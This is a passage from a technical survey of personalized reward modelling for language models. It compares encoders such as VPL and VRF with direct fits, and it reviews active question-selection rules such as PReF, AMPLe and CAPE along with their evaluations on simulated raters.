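In a test with 1,500 invented personas, a language model judged FSPO's responses better than an unpersonalized model's 82.6% of the time. FSPO can also have the model write a description of the rater before it responds, which raised the rate to 90.3%, close to the 90.9% that the original model achieved when given the persona's true description. VPL reached 67.3%.

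The step has a practical drawback: training it requires a correct description of each rater, which exists for invented personas but rarely for people. The personas were also unusually consistent. Singh and colleagues revised them until the average entropy of a persona's choice fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is roughly the difference between making the same choice 66% and 97% of the time. (They also tested FSPO with real participants, whose answers we come to later.)

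| Method | How it combines the comparisons | What it produces for each rater | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Self-attention | A Gaussian over a vector z | No |
| Neural-process model | Average | A single vector z | No |
| VRF | Product of Gaussians | K weights | No |
| Group Preference Optimization | Attention from each new answer | Predictions only | No |
| FSPO | Text in a prompt | Responses, and optionally a description | It can |

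The transformers can represent tastes that a weighted sum can't. If Chloe likes formal letters and casual recipes, a single weight on formality is wrong for one of them. The weighted sum needs a separate component for formality in letters, whereas a transformer can compare a new prompt with her earlier ones and rely on her choices on the most similar ones.

In exchange, the system gives up a convex loss with a single best answer and the matrix H, which shows which of Chloe's tastes are still uncertain. With explicit weights, it only has to store K numbers for her and compute one short sum to score a new response, while a transformer has to process her comparisons, or a cached version of them, along with each new response. Long responses can quickly fill FSPO's prompt, a problem Group Preference Optimization avoids by compressing each example into one item.

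### How much time does an encoder save?

Lee and colleagues timed adaptation on PRISM. VRF took 0.6 milliseconds per rater and VPL 0.2, while PAL, LoRe and PReF, which fit the weights by gradient descent, took between 83 and 114. These times exclude the language model pass that every method needs to compute the embeddings or component scores. For a million raters, 0.6 milliseconds each adds up to ten minutes, and 114 milliseconds to 32 hours.

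Chloe wouldn't notice a tenth of a second, so the saving matters mainly to a service that updates millions of people at once or recomputes weights very often. Part of the saving also reflects the choice of optimizer. A logistic regression with a dozen weights and ten comparisons needs only a few steps of Newton's method, each of which solves a dozen linear equations, and should take around a millisecond or less on an ordinary processor. Speed alone is therefore a weak reason to replace a convex fit with an encoder, although it is a good reason to replace the fine-tuning of a whole network.

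### Are the predicted probabilities accurate?

A model is well calibrated if the choices it predicts with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence. Lee and colleagues compared VRF with a non-personalized baseline, counting seen and unseen raters together. The TL;DR dataset contains people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with either 100 or 150 training comparisons from each seen rater.

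| Dataset | Calibration error, baseline | Calibration error, VRF | Log loss, baseline | Log loss, VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse raters | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.258 | 0.175 |
| PRISM | 8.4% | 2.7% | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons | 13.5% | 7.6% | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons | 11.6% | 12.2% | 0.728 | 0.720 |

VRF is clearly better calibrated on PRISM and on the smaller version of TL;DR, and slightly worse on the larger one. Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. A model that always answers "50%" has a log loss of 0.693. On the larger TL;DR set, both models do worse than that because they are so overconfident when wrong, even though the baseline picks the right summary about 61% of the time.

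VRF's advantage may not all come from information about the rater. Its loss always pulls predictions toward 50%, which improves any overconfident model. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the baseline's reward differences by one well-chosen constant, might improve the baseline as much, but the comparison doesn't include it. It also leaves out LoRe and PReF. The test covers only predicted choices. It doesn't check whether the estimated weights are less accurate for raters with a large σ, which matters more for deciding when to stop asking Chloe questions.

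### When the encoder ignores the rater

An encoder may not respond to Chloe's answers, whereas a direct fit always does. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL often produces the same distribution for everyone. This problem, called posterior collapse, is well known in variational autoencoders, the networks that inspired VPL.

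Early in training, z is mostly noise. The reward model can predict many choices from the full text of the prompt and response without knowing the rater, so it learns to give z little influence. Making z more informative then barely improves the predictions, while the divergence penalty keeps pushing the encoder's output toward the prior. Training can settle at μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every rater, where the penalty is zero and a given response gets the same reward for all raters.

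Kim and Kim measured collapse by counting active units, the entries of z whose mean varies noticeably from one set of comparisons to another. They trained VPL on simulated raters of four types, using two language models, three values of β and three random seeds for each combination. No run had any active units. Accuracy was about 57%, the same as the non-personalized baseline.

The results for two types of rater are more puzzling. The smallest β, 0.0000003, led to total collapse with both models, while a β ten times larger left about 90% of the units active. If the divergence penalty were the main cause of collapse, the weakest penalty should have been the least likely to produce it. Even with those units active, accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of the baseline, so an encoder can evidently react to a rater's comparisons without extracting anything useful from them.

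These findings seem to contradict the large gains that Poddar and colleagues reported on a dataset with the same name, but the two versions probably differ. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which their two types of rater agreed, so a non-personalized model scored about 50%. In Kim and Kim's version it scored 62%, which suggests that both types accepted the same answer on many pairs. Such pairs train the reward model to ignore z, and Kobalczyk and colleagues saw a similar decline when raters disagreed less often. Real people agree on a lot, so collapse is a serious risk in practice. But collapse can't fully explain VPL's weak results, because a fully collapsed model should roughly match the baseline, and VPL scored between 1.4 and 3.7 points below it on unseen raters in tests by Lee and colleagues.

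Kim and Kim also offer a simple test, which is to swap the chosen and rejected responses in all of a rater's comparisons and run the encoder again. The swap creates an imaginary rater with opposite tastes. A collapsed encoder's output doesn't change, but in an encoder that had learned to separate the raters, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed the same. Penalized logistic regression always passes this test when the penalty pulls toward zero. If Chloe's three answers were reversed, her weights would be (−0.82, −0.06), with the same error bars.

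Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning, builds the test into training with an extra loss:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and η balances the two parts. The loss is lowest when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same direction. The method also reshapes the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution and lets the strength of the rater's signal control how much z affects the reward. At least 70% of units stayed active in every setting. Accuracy rose from 57% to about 62% with four types of rater, and by about one point with two types. Training time increased by less than 2%.

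The extra loss guarantees only that the encoder's output depends on the labels. The encoder could achieve a low loss by recording which texts Chloe chose, without capturing what they have in common. Accuracy on unseen raters is still the decisive check, ideally along with the previous section's control, in which the model adapts to the wrong person's answers. In a similar test, Kim and Kim replaced z with a random draw from the prior, and VPL's predictions hardly changed.

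### When more answers stop helping

If the components are right and the questions varied, a direct fit keeps approaching Chloe's true weights as she answers more, but an encoder isn't guaranteed to. Each multiplier in the penalized fit, σ(−w · dᵢ), depends on how surprising an answer is given all the others. An encoder that processes each comparison separately, as VRF and the neural-process model do, has to represent each answer without information about the others. Collecting more answers doesn't remove the resulting error.

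Averaging also discards the number of answers, as the repeated questions showed. Self-attention alone doesn't restore it, because it also computes averages with weights that sum to one. Real answers aren't exact repeats, so a network may pick up clues to the count, which could also easily be added as an input. VRF retains the count because it sums the answers' precisions, but this creates a different problem. In training on PRISM, its encoder gets three comparisons per rater on average, whereas unseen raters supply between nine and ten. If the individual spreads are similar, σ for unseen raters is a little over half its usual size in training. That alone can shift weight toward narrower components, even if the additional answers only confirm the first three.

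There is little evidence that encoders' accuracy levels off as raters supply more comparisons. Lee and colleagues point out that on PersonalLLM and TL;DR, LoRe and PReF became more accurate as unseen raters supplied more comparisons, whereas VRF was already the most accurate method with one. This suggests that VRF may gain less from additional comparisons, but it doesn't establish a plateau. The neural-process model was still improving at ten answers, and VPL did better with longer sets of comparisons. Encoders are most likely to have trouble when given far more answers than were used in training, and none of these tests goes that far.

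A system could use an encoder such as VRF's to estimate Chloe's weights from her first few answers, then run an ordinary fit on her later answers, with the penalty centered on those estimates instead of the population weights. The fit should exclude her first answers because the encoder has already used them, and counting them twice would make the system overconfident.

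## Which comparisons should a new rater be asked to make?

So far Chloe has compared whatever pairs the system happened to show her. If the system chooses the pairs, it may learn as much from fewer answers.

We can value a question by how many bits of uncertainty about a rater's weights we expect its answer to remove. Suppose we know nothing yet about Chloe's taste in length, so her weight on length has a standard deviation of 1. Asking her to compare two responses that differ by 1 in length and are otherwise alike should then remove about 0.14 bits.

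Random pairs often give much less information. Many differ mainly in ways that everyone judges alike. If raters' weights on accuracy have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of only 0.2, a pair that differs by 1 in accuracy gives about 0.003 bits, because all the plausible weights predict nearly the same answer. Other pairs add little to what we already know. Once we have estimated the formality weight at 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, another pair that differs by 1 in formality gives about 0.04 bits.

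### Rules for choosing the next pair

Each rule below scores a candidate pair using the answers so far. As before, d is the difference in component scores and H is the matrix of second derivatives, including the penalty. The probability that Chloe prefers the first response is p.

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, meaning that p, averaged over the posterior, is closest to 50%.

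Halving discards all weights that contradict an answer. It picks the pair that splits the remaining weights into two equally probable sets.

PReF picks the pair whose reward difference w · d is least certain. The variance of that difference is dᵀH⁻¹d.

D-optimal design comes from the statistics of planning experiments. The plausible weights form roughly an ellipse, whose area shrinks as the determinant of H grows. A new answer adds p(1 − p)ddᵀ to H, which multiplies the determinant by

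1 + p(1 − p) dᵀH⁻¹d

So D-optimal design uses PReF's score times p(1 − p), which marks down pairs whose answers are easy to predict.

Expected information gain is the value in bits used above. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, write it as

entropy(average of p over the posterior) − average over the posterior of entropy(p)

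A good question is one whose answer we can't predict because the plausible sets of weights each give a confident answer, but they disagree. Scoring questions this way requires only the entropy of a two-way answer, so the system doesn't have to refit the posterior for each possible answer to every candidate pair.

The table gives each rule's choice after Chloe's three answers, with the penalty β = 1. It covers only pairs for which d has length 1.

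| Rule | Next pair (formality, length) |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | (−0.08, 1.00) |
| Halving, with answers taken as exact | (−0.16, 0.99) |
| PReF | (0.64, 0.77) |
| D-optimal design | (0.24, 0.97) |
| Expected information gain | About (0.3, 0.95) |

The choices differ, but each gives about 0.10 bits of information, and even the worst possible direction gives 0.09. The size of the difference matters far more than its direction. Doubling PReF's pair to (1.29, 1.53) raises the information gained to about 0.25 bits. With only two components and three varied answers, no direction is yet much more uncertain than the others, so a clever rule can't improve much on a simple one.

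### Why the hardest question to predict can be worthless

The rules differ most on pairs that are nearly alike. Before Chloe has answered anything, the predicted probability that she prefers the first response is 50% for two identical responses, and also for two that differ by 4 in formality. Uncertainty sampling therefore ranks the two pairs equally, although her answer would provide no information for the identical pair and about 0.6 bits for the other.

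Houlsby and colleagues trace this fault to mixing up two kinds of uncertainty. We may be unable to predict an answer because we don't know Chloe's weights, or because she has no clear preference. We learn from her answer only in the first case. The rules agree when every answer is equally noisy, as in many models of numerical scores, because the second term of the formula is then constant. They can disagree in a choice model, where the noise depends on the pair.

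Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem in robotics. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, they taught a simulated car to drive by asking people to compare short trajectories. Their algorithm generated each pair to remove as much volume as possible from the set of plausible rewards. In their driving tests, it learned faster than methods that didn't choose their comparisons or didn't generate them.

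When a rater chooses between two options, volume removal picks the pair whose predicted answer is closest to 50–50. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical trajectories satisfy this rule perfectly. They conclude that the method works in practice only because the optimizer usually gets stuck on some other, more useful pair. A household robot following the rule might ask whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, which nobody could answer.

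Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain and tested both with real people, 15 in simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method they came from. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behavior learned from them. In simulations, though, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. Information gain is clearly better than a rule that looks for close calls, but some of that advantage arises because close calls make poor questions.

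### How PReF chooses its questions

Shenfeld and colleagues start with a random pair and then repeat these steps:

1. Fit the weights ŵ to all the answers so far and compute H at ŵ.
2. Form a confidence region of all weights w for which (w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) ≤ ζ². With two components this is an ellipse around ŵ.
3. Find its longest axis, which is the eigenvector ν of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue.
4. Generate one response whose component scores are close to ½ν and another whose scores are close to −½ν, so that they differ by ν.
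5. Ask the rater which one they prefer.

For Chloe, ν is (0.64, 0.77). Her second question set formality against length, so we know more about how she trades one for the other than about how she feels when both increase together. The next pair should therefore compare a longer, more formal response with a shorter, more casual one, such as the wedding letter and the three casual lines. However, the ellipse is almost a circle, with a standard deviation of 0.85 along ν and 0.80 across it. One answer would reduce the standard deviation along ν to about 0.79.

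To make the calculation easy, Shenfeld and colleagues evaluate H at the fitted weights instead of at every candidate, and they compensate by enlarging the confidence region, whose size is ζ. Their bound on ζ includes the factor e^K, which is about 400 for six components and 3,000 for eight. The proof in their appendix gives a larger factor, because its exponent also grows with the number of questions and as the penalty gets weaker. A region that large is useless as an error bar, but its size doesn't affect the choice of question, since ζ multiplies every pair's score by the same amount. Shenfeld and colleagues suspect that a better analysis would shrink the region.

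In their simulations, which used language models as raters, 15 chosen questions gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones, a 2.7-fold reduction. This gain is much larger than the two-component example suggests. Their models have six or eight components, so random pairs have more chances to leave some direction untested. Part of the gain could also come from the chosen pairs differing more than the random ones.

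### Do the questions need to depend on the answers?

Chloe's answers affect H only through the factors p(1 − p), which stay close to ¼ while the predicted rewards are similar. With β = 1, PReF's next direction ranges only from (0.64, 0.77) to (0.55, 0.84) across the eight possible sets of answers to her first three questions, so almost every rater would get nearly the same fourth question.

If so, a system could prepare a good questionnaire before anyone signs up. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2025) do this for image generation, again with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Since nobody's weights are known in advance, they treat all the answers to a question as equally likely and choose the set of questions that is most informative as a whole. Their method can use the D-optimal criterion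 or others, such as the average variance of the weights (A-optimal) or of the predictions (V-optimal). It needed fewer questions than random selection in tests that included answers from GPT-4.1-mini. The rater also never waits for the system to choose the next question.

The answers matter more when the estimated weights are large. With the weaker penalty of 0.02, which made Chloe's weight vector about five times as long, PReF's next direction becomes (0.92, 0.38). The next question would be mostly about formality, although the fitted weights already make her answer almost certain. Predictable answers add almost nothing to H, so the direction in which she has been most consistent remains the most uncertain one. By a rough normal approximation, this question would provide about 0.35 bits of information, compared with 0.5 for one almost entirely about length. Including the factor p(1 − p),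 as D-optimal design does, corrects for this with little extra computation.

### When a rater gives a wrong answer

Market researchers adapted questions to individual respondents long before chatbot developers did. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester use each survey choice to rule out some of the possible weights. The weights that agree with all the choices form a many-sided region, or polyhedron, and they choose the next question to shrink it as fast as possible. They applied the method to the design of executive education programs, with 354 people each choosing among four programs at a time.

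If we treat Chloe's three answers as exact, the weights that fit them form a wedge, which a question about length alone would cut roughly in half. But if her second answer was a slip and she really likes length more than formality, her true weights are already outside the wedge, and every later question explores the wrong region. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) acknowledges that the original methods let such errors propagate. It adds a probability of error to each answer and allows an informative prior.

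Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, use a similar correction for language models. Their method, AMPLe, assumes that the components are given, such as scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each weight vector by 1 − γ if the vector agrees with the answer and by γ if it doesn't. With γ = 0.2, one wrong answer reduces the probability of Chloe's true weights by a factor of four relative to weights that agree with it. A later correct answer cancels this for any of those weights that disagree with it.

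AMPLe asks about the pair whose two possible answers are closest to equally likely. This is generalized binary search, a form of halving that allows for errors. Because the update uses only which response is better, the rule gives two responses that barely differ the same score as two that differ a lot in the same direction. Real raters make more mistakes on pairs that barely differ, so AMPLe doesn't fully solve the problem that Bıyık and colleagues found.

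Oh and colleagues tested the choice of questions and the new update separately with simulated raters. With the new update, raters preferred responses based on chosen questions over those based on random questions 75.7% of the time. With an ordinary logistic update, they did so only 47.6% of the time, so choosing the questions brought no benefit.

The ordinary update does badly partly because the weights must sum to one, so they can't grow to reflect how consistent a rater is. If the model assumes a rater is less consistent than they really are, the best fit exaggerates whichever weight is largest. PReF's weights can take any size, so it should suffer less from this error, but the result still shows that better questions don't make up for a poor estimator.

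AMPLe isn't especially quick, either. With four attributes, it needed about 20 answers to settle on the right weights when the rater never made mistakes and about 40 when the rater sometimes did. Oh and colleagues also assume that a person's weights are the same for every task.

### Asking about criteria directly

A system can also ask Chloe what she likes instead of showing her two responses. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CAPE. Each question names a criterion, such as a conversational tone, and the user says how much they want it or that they have no strong preference. Because users don't compare responses, CAPE's results aren't directly comparable with those of PReF or AMPLe.

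CAPE first learns how preferences go together from the complete profiles of earlier users. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. When a new user answers a question, CAPE uses Bayes' rule to update its predictions for all the other criteria, including those it will never ask about. It then asks either the question with the least predictable answer or the one with the highest expected information gain, depending on which rule did better on validation data.

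In one example, two users get the same first question, about conversational tone. The user who wants a conversational tone then gets a question about humor, and the user who rejects it gets one about formal definitions.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social reasoning problems. The users were simulated, and each cared about only two to four of the 15 criteria the system could ask about. Responses were scored on a scale where 0% is a response written without any information about the user and 100% is one written with their full profile. After five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8%, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask good questions averaged 68.5%.

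With five questions, CAPE scored about five points higher than a system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences. That system scored between 72% and 82% on the four sets of problems, averaging 75.5%, and it beat the model trained by reinforcement learning on three of them. Comparing CAPE only with that model therefore overstates the value of the questions. Choosing the questions well contributed little, since five chosen questions did as well as six random ones. Most of CAPE's gain over average preferences came from knowing how preferences are related.

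That knowledge could also help choose response pairs. Suppose the formality and length weights from the earlier example, which have a correlation of 0.5 across raters, each have a standard deviation of 1. Before Chloe answers anything, the reward difference has a variance of 1.5 for the pair (0.71, 0.71) and 0.5 for (0.71, −0.71). People vary most in whether they like long, formal responses, so a first question about that teaches us more. PReF starts from a prior that treats the two weights as independent, so it would score the two pairs equally.

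Asking directly has two requirements that comparisons avoid: somebody has to name the criteria in advance, and people have to know what they like.

### Chosen questions with real people

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, tried information-gain questions on the choices of 20 people, who each judged the same 600 pairs of AI-designed app screens. The model describes a new person as a mixture of earlier participants, and each question is chosen to find out which of them the new person most resembles. This mixture is close to a reward with 19 components, one for each earlier participant, and non-negative weights that sum to one.

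When Peng and colleagues left out one participant at a time, the model predicted 61.1% of that person's choices before they had answered any questions and 62.1% after they had answered eight chosen ones. For comparison, two participants agreed on 62.4% of pairs on average. Every method in the test used the same eight questions, so we can't tell how well random questions would have worked, but they could hardly have done much worse, since the chosen ones added only one percentage point.

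In a second study, with 12 new people, the model picked screens from a set generated for each person, and its picks won 60% of their comparisons. A language model that chose from the same screens using each person's written description of their tastes won 51%. Some participants who said they liked minimal designs preferred denser ones when these made browsing easier, so comparisons can reveal preferences that people don't state. However, this study didn't test the shared preferences without the eight answers. In the first study, the model was nearly as accurate without those answers, so the shared preferences may explain most of its higher win rate.

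### What chosen questions can cost

PReF generates responses to match target scores, which can produce unnatural pairs. The direction we know least about may be one in which ordinary responses hardly ever differ, so asking Chloe about it uses up her patience on something that will rarely affect her. Active reward learning has a broader version of this problem. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites earlier work showing that reducing uncertainty about the parameters can be a poor way to improve what the reward is used for. V-optimal design helps because it reduces the uncertainty of predictions on a chosen set of pairs, which can be ordinary ones.

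Choosing informative pairs also assumes that Chloe considers both responses carefully. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes the judgment a person would reach after taking in everything relevant from the label they actually give, which depends on what they noticed. If Chloe skims the long letter, her choice may reflect only its formal opening, but PReF would still treat it as evidence about both formality and length.

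A rater who can't decide should be able to say so. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" button and include it in the choice model. With their settings, a rater shown two identical options presses it 46% of the time. In simulations, adding the button reduced wrong answers under both of their selection rules.

They also give a rule for when to stop. Each question gets a cost, such as the time it takes, in the same units as information. The system stops when even the best remaining question costs more than it is expected to teach. If each question cost Chloe the equivalent of 0.15 bits, a fourth question that differed by 1 wouldn't be worth asking, but one that differed by 2 would. (The proof that this rule is optimal treats later questions as fixed in advance, so it ignores the chance that one answer makes a much better question available.)

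The most serious risk is that the components are wrong. Chloe's error bars, which come from H, shrink with every informative answer, even if the components can't describe her preferences. If the missing component is humor, as in the earlier example, the system will keep asking about formality and length, narrowing the error bars on two weights that hardly matter to her. Generated pairs increase this risk because they exploit whatever the network has learned to score as formal, including its mistakes, so a response can score high on the formality component without seeming formal to anyone.

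Mixing a few random pairs from ordinary use into the questionnaire would help catch this. If, across many new raters, the fitted weights predict the answers on these random pairs no better than the population weights do, the chosen questions are measuring something that doesn't matter in practice. Accuracy on the chosen pairs can't show this, because the system picked them for being unlike the pairs Chloe will normally see.

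## How well do the methods predict simulated raters?

Nobody knows Chloe's true weights, and she won't answer enough extra questions for a test set, so most tests of these methods use simulated raters. Researchers write a rule for choosing between responses, apply it to as many pairs as they need, and decide how much the raters disagree. The amount of disagreement they choose largely determines how much a personalized model can gain.

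### How researchers build a rater

PersonalLLM contains 10,402 prompts. Each has responses from eight language models, and ten reward models score every response. Bose and colleagues simulated each rater by drawing ten random non-negative weights that sum to one. A rater's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores. In each comparison, the rater picks their highest-scoring response to a prompt over their lowest-scoring one.

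This recipe is the shared-component model with K = 10, with LoRe's constraint on the weights and no noise in the answers. The pairs are also easy to predict, because a rater's favorite of eight responses is usually better than their least favorite by most other standards too.

A parameter α controls how evenly each rater's weights are spread over the ten reward models. At α = 0.001, which Bose and colleagues call "very diverse", nearly all of a rater's weight falls on one reward model, so there are effectively ten types of rater. With 1,000 raters in the training data, an unseen rater is nearly identical to about 100 of them, and identifying the rater's type takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. At α = 0.1, labeled "near uniform", the weights are still far from even. Their squares add up to 0.55 on average, compared with 0.1 for ten equal weights and 1 for a single reward model.

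Barreto and colleagues built raters from 13 features that a program can compute, such as the length of a response, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater either likes or dislikes each feature (a weight of +1 or −1), so there are 8,192 possible raters. A rater always picks the response with the higher weighted total. In the standard setting, a rater likes each feature with probability 0.7, independently of the others.

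Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the raters. Their Attributes dataset has seven attributes, including length, formality and humor, each with two opposite traits. They told GPT-4o that it prefers two traits from different attributes, such as verbose and polite, which gives 84 possible raters. All 84 judged the same 100 pairs of responses. A language model wrote the responses to display such traits, so one response in a pair might be long and formal and the other engaging and confident. Each trait belongs to 12 raters, so an unseen rater is a new combination of familiar traits.

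They also had GPT-4o play the 1,500 PRISM participants, using the profiles those people had written about their values, background and wishes for a chatbot. They needed these synthetic labels because PReF's training relies on different raters judging the same pairs, which the real participants didn't do. They kept 2,262 controversial prompts and, for each, paired an existing response with a version that another language model had revised to suit a randomly chosen participant. Fifty simulated participants judged each pair. As in the Attributes data, the pairs differ in ways meant to divide the raters.

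### Raters with 13 likes and dislikes

Barreto and colleagues trained their reward-feature model on 60 of these raters and tested it on 500 others. The table gives its accuracy with 32 components:

| Comparisons from each new rater | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (non-personalized baseline) | 62.6% |
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

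With five answers or fewer, the personalized model does worse than the model that ignores the rater. Adaptation fits the new weights without using the population's preferences, so it has to learn what most raters have in common from those few answers. Starting from population weights should avoid much of this loss. The improvement from five to ten answers is oddly steep. Barreto and colleagues added the three smallest sample sizes as an extension of the main experiment, so a difference between the runs may have contributed.

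The baseline isn't a weak opponent. If a rater likes each feature with probability 0.7, the best guess for a stranger is that they like all 13. Suppose the features vary independently and equally across pairs. The stranger's true reward then has an average correlation of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 with this guess. If the differences are normally distributed, the guess is right with probability

½ + arcsin(0.4)/π = 63%

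The baseline is therefore about as accurate as a model can be without knowing anything about the rater. The gains of 8 points from 10 answers and 14 points from 30 answers must come from learning the rater's tastes.

Accuracy improves little after 30 answers, even though these raters never make mistakes and a perfect model would score 100%. Ninety answers should be plenty to estimate 13 likes and dislikes, so the remaining errors probably come from the components. Barreto and colleagues expected the features that depend on meaning, such as the count of synonyms, to be the hardest to learn. Accuracy also rose as they increased the number of seen raters from 20 to 100, which is consistent with the components limiting accuracy.

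As we saw, refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model gains almost nothing; with ten answers, it reached 62.9%. The comparison with the reward-feature model isn't quite fair, because the refit has to estimate 1,024 weights instead of 32, which is much harder. A fairer test would first compress the 1,024 features to 32.

The simulated raters also preferred the adapted model's choice of response more often than the baseline's. For each prompt, Barreto and colleagues collected 40 responses from two language models that hadn't supplied the training data. The baseline and the model adapted to 30 answers then picked one response each. The adapted model's advantage grew with the number of responses to choose from.

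### Can a language model infer the taste from examples?

Barreto and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a rater's choices in the prompt and asked them to predict the rater's choice on a new pair. Both did about as well as chance. Both models date from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

The instructions may also have contributed to the failure. They told the models to act as an impartial judge and to be as objective as possible. They described the ten choices as earlier ratings that would help explain the task, but didn't mention that the choices came from one person whose taste the model should imitate. A model that followed these instructions would have judged the general quality of the responses.

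Barreto and colleagues similarly suggest that the models did not use the examples and instead applied their own standards, which have little to do with the number of adverbs. To check this, they created a rater whose choices depend only on helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4. Gemini predicted this rater's choices 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o reached 63.9% with ten. The models were more accurate when the rater's standards matched their own, but the examples still did not help.

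### Reward models as raters

In another experiment, each rater was a reward model. Barreto and colleagues used eight public reward models to label one dataset and the ten from PersonalLLM to label another. They trained the components on all but one of the reward models, adapted to the one left out using 50 of its comparisons, and then predicted its choices. This is a harder test of the shared-component assumption because the raters were not designed to share components.

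In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the baseline and the refitted last layer. Barreto and colleagues suspect that its advantage would be larger with real people, because each simulated rater is a reward model that averages many people's opinions, which smooths out their differences.

However, the experiment included only pairs on which at least three of the eight reward models disagreed with the majority, so even a perfect prediction of the majority's choice is right for at most five of the eight, or 62.5%. Ordinary use includes many pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, and personalization can't help there. The filter therefore exaggerates the benefit of personalization, while the smoothing understates it, and the experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

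### Language models as raters

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL on the Attributes data. The figures are win rates, the share of cases in which a simulated rater prefers the personalized response to one from the original model:

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

(The table's caption identifies them as win rates, although Shenfeld and colleagues introduce the comparison as one of AUC-ROC, which measures how well the rewards separate preferred from rejected responses.)

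The 95% intervals are about ±2 points, so PReF and VPL are tied at five answers. PReF then keeps improving while VPL stops at 80%, which fits the earlier concern that encoders may make poor use of additional answers. Each rater has only two traits to identify, so both methods make most of their gains within five answers. The ranking of PReF and VPL may also depend on the task. When Barreto and colleagues compared their linear model with VPL on the four seen raters from VPL's own evaluation, the linear model scored 61.6% and VPL scored 61.5%.

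On the PRISM prompts with synthetic labels, PReF's responses won 76.7% of comparisons with unpersonalized ones after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Responses based on the participants' own system prompts won 61.9%. Shenfeld and colleagues take this as a clear advantage over prompting, but PReF learned from choices made by a language model playing the participants, and a language model also judged the results. The participants wrote their system prompts without knowing what that judge would like. PReF may therefore have learned the judge's idea of each participant better than it learned what the participant wants.

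*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) tests adaptation during a short tutoring session. Language models play students with hidden preferences, and each student sees answers in two of six teaching styles per question. The score is regret, the total amount by which the two displayed answers fall short of the student's best option. A method that learns from earlier students and adapts to each new one removed 44–48% of the excess regret of random pairs. That is more than half of what a linear model fitted to each student in hindsight could achieve, so better estimates could still reduce regret considerably.

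### Two opposite results on PersonalLLM

For the most diverse unseen raters in PersonalLLM, Bose and colleagues reported 93.3% for LoRe and 86.4% for the non-personalized baseline. In 2026, Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with raters generated the same way, again using nine answers from each new rater. This time LoRe scored 88.6%, below the baseline's 90.5%.

A third comparison comes from Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, who propose supplementing each rater's comparisons with responses that nobody has judged. Their model guesses whether the rater would like each of these responses and trains on its confident guesses. They give their main PersonalLLM results for α = 0.1. The table shows accuracy on unseen raters, in percent:

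| Method | α = 0.001, Bose and colleagues | α = 0.001, Lee and colleagues | α = 0.1, Bose and colleagues | α = 0.1, Lee and colleagues | α = 0.1, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 76.1 | 58.9 | 83.7 | 60.0 | 82.4 |
| Non-personalized baseline | 86.4 | 90.5 | 93.1 | 94.6 | 89.0 |
| VPL | 86.5 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 91.5 | 89.8 |
| PAL | 86.5 | 89.3 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 85.2 |
| LoRe | 93.3 | 88.6 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 |
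| PReF | – | 81.1 | – | 90.4 | – |
| Meta Reward Modeling | – | – | – | – | 92.0 |
| VRF | – | 95.1 | – | 96.4 | – |
| PerSPL | – | – | – | – | 95.5 |

In all three comparisons, the winner is the method that the researchers were proposing.

Chance can't explain the conflict over LoRe, because its results varied by only about a point between runs in the first comparison and less in the second. The setups differ in several ways:

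- Bose and colleagues froze a pretrained reward model and trained a single linear layer on its embeddings, which have 4,096 numbers each. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small general language model, and added a two-layer head.
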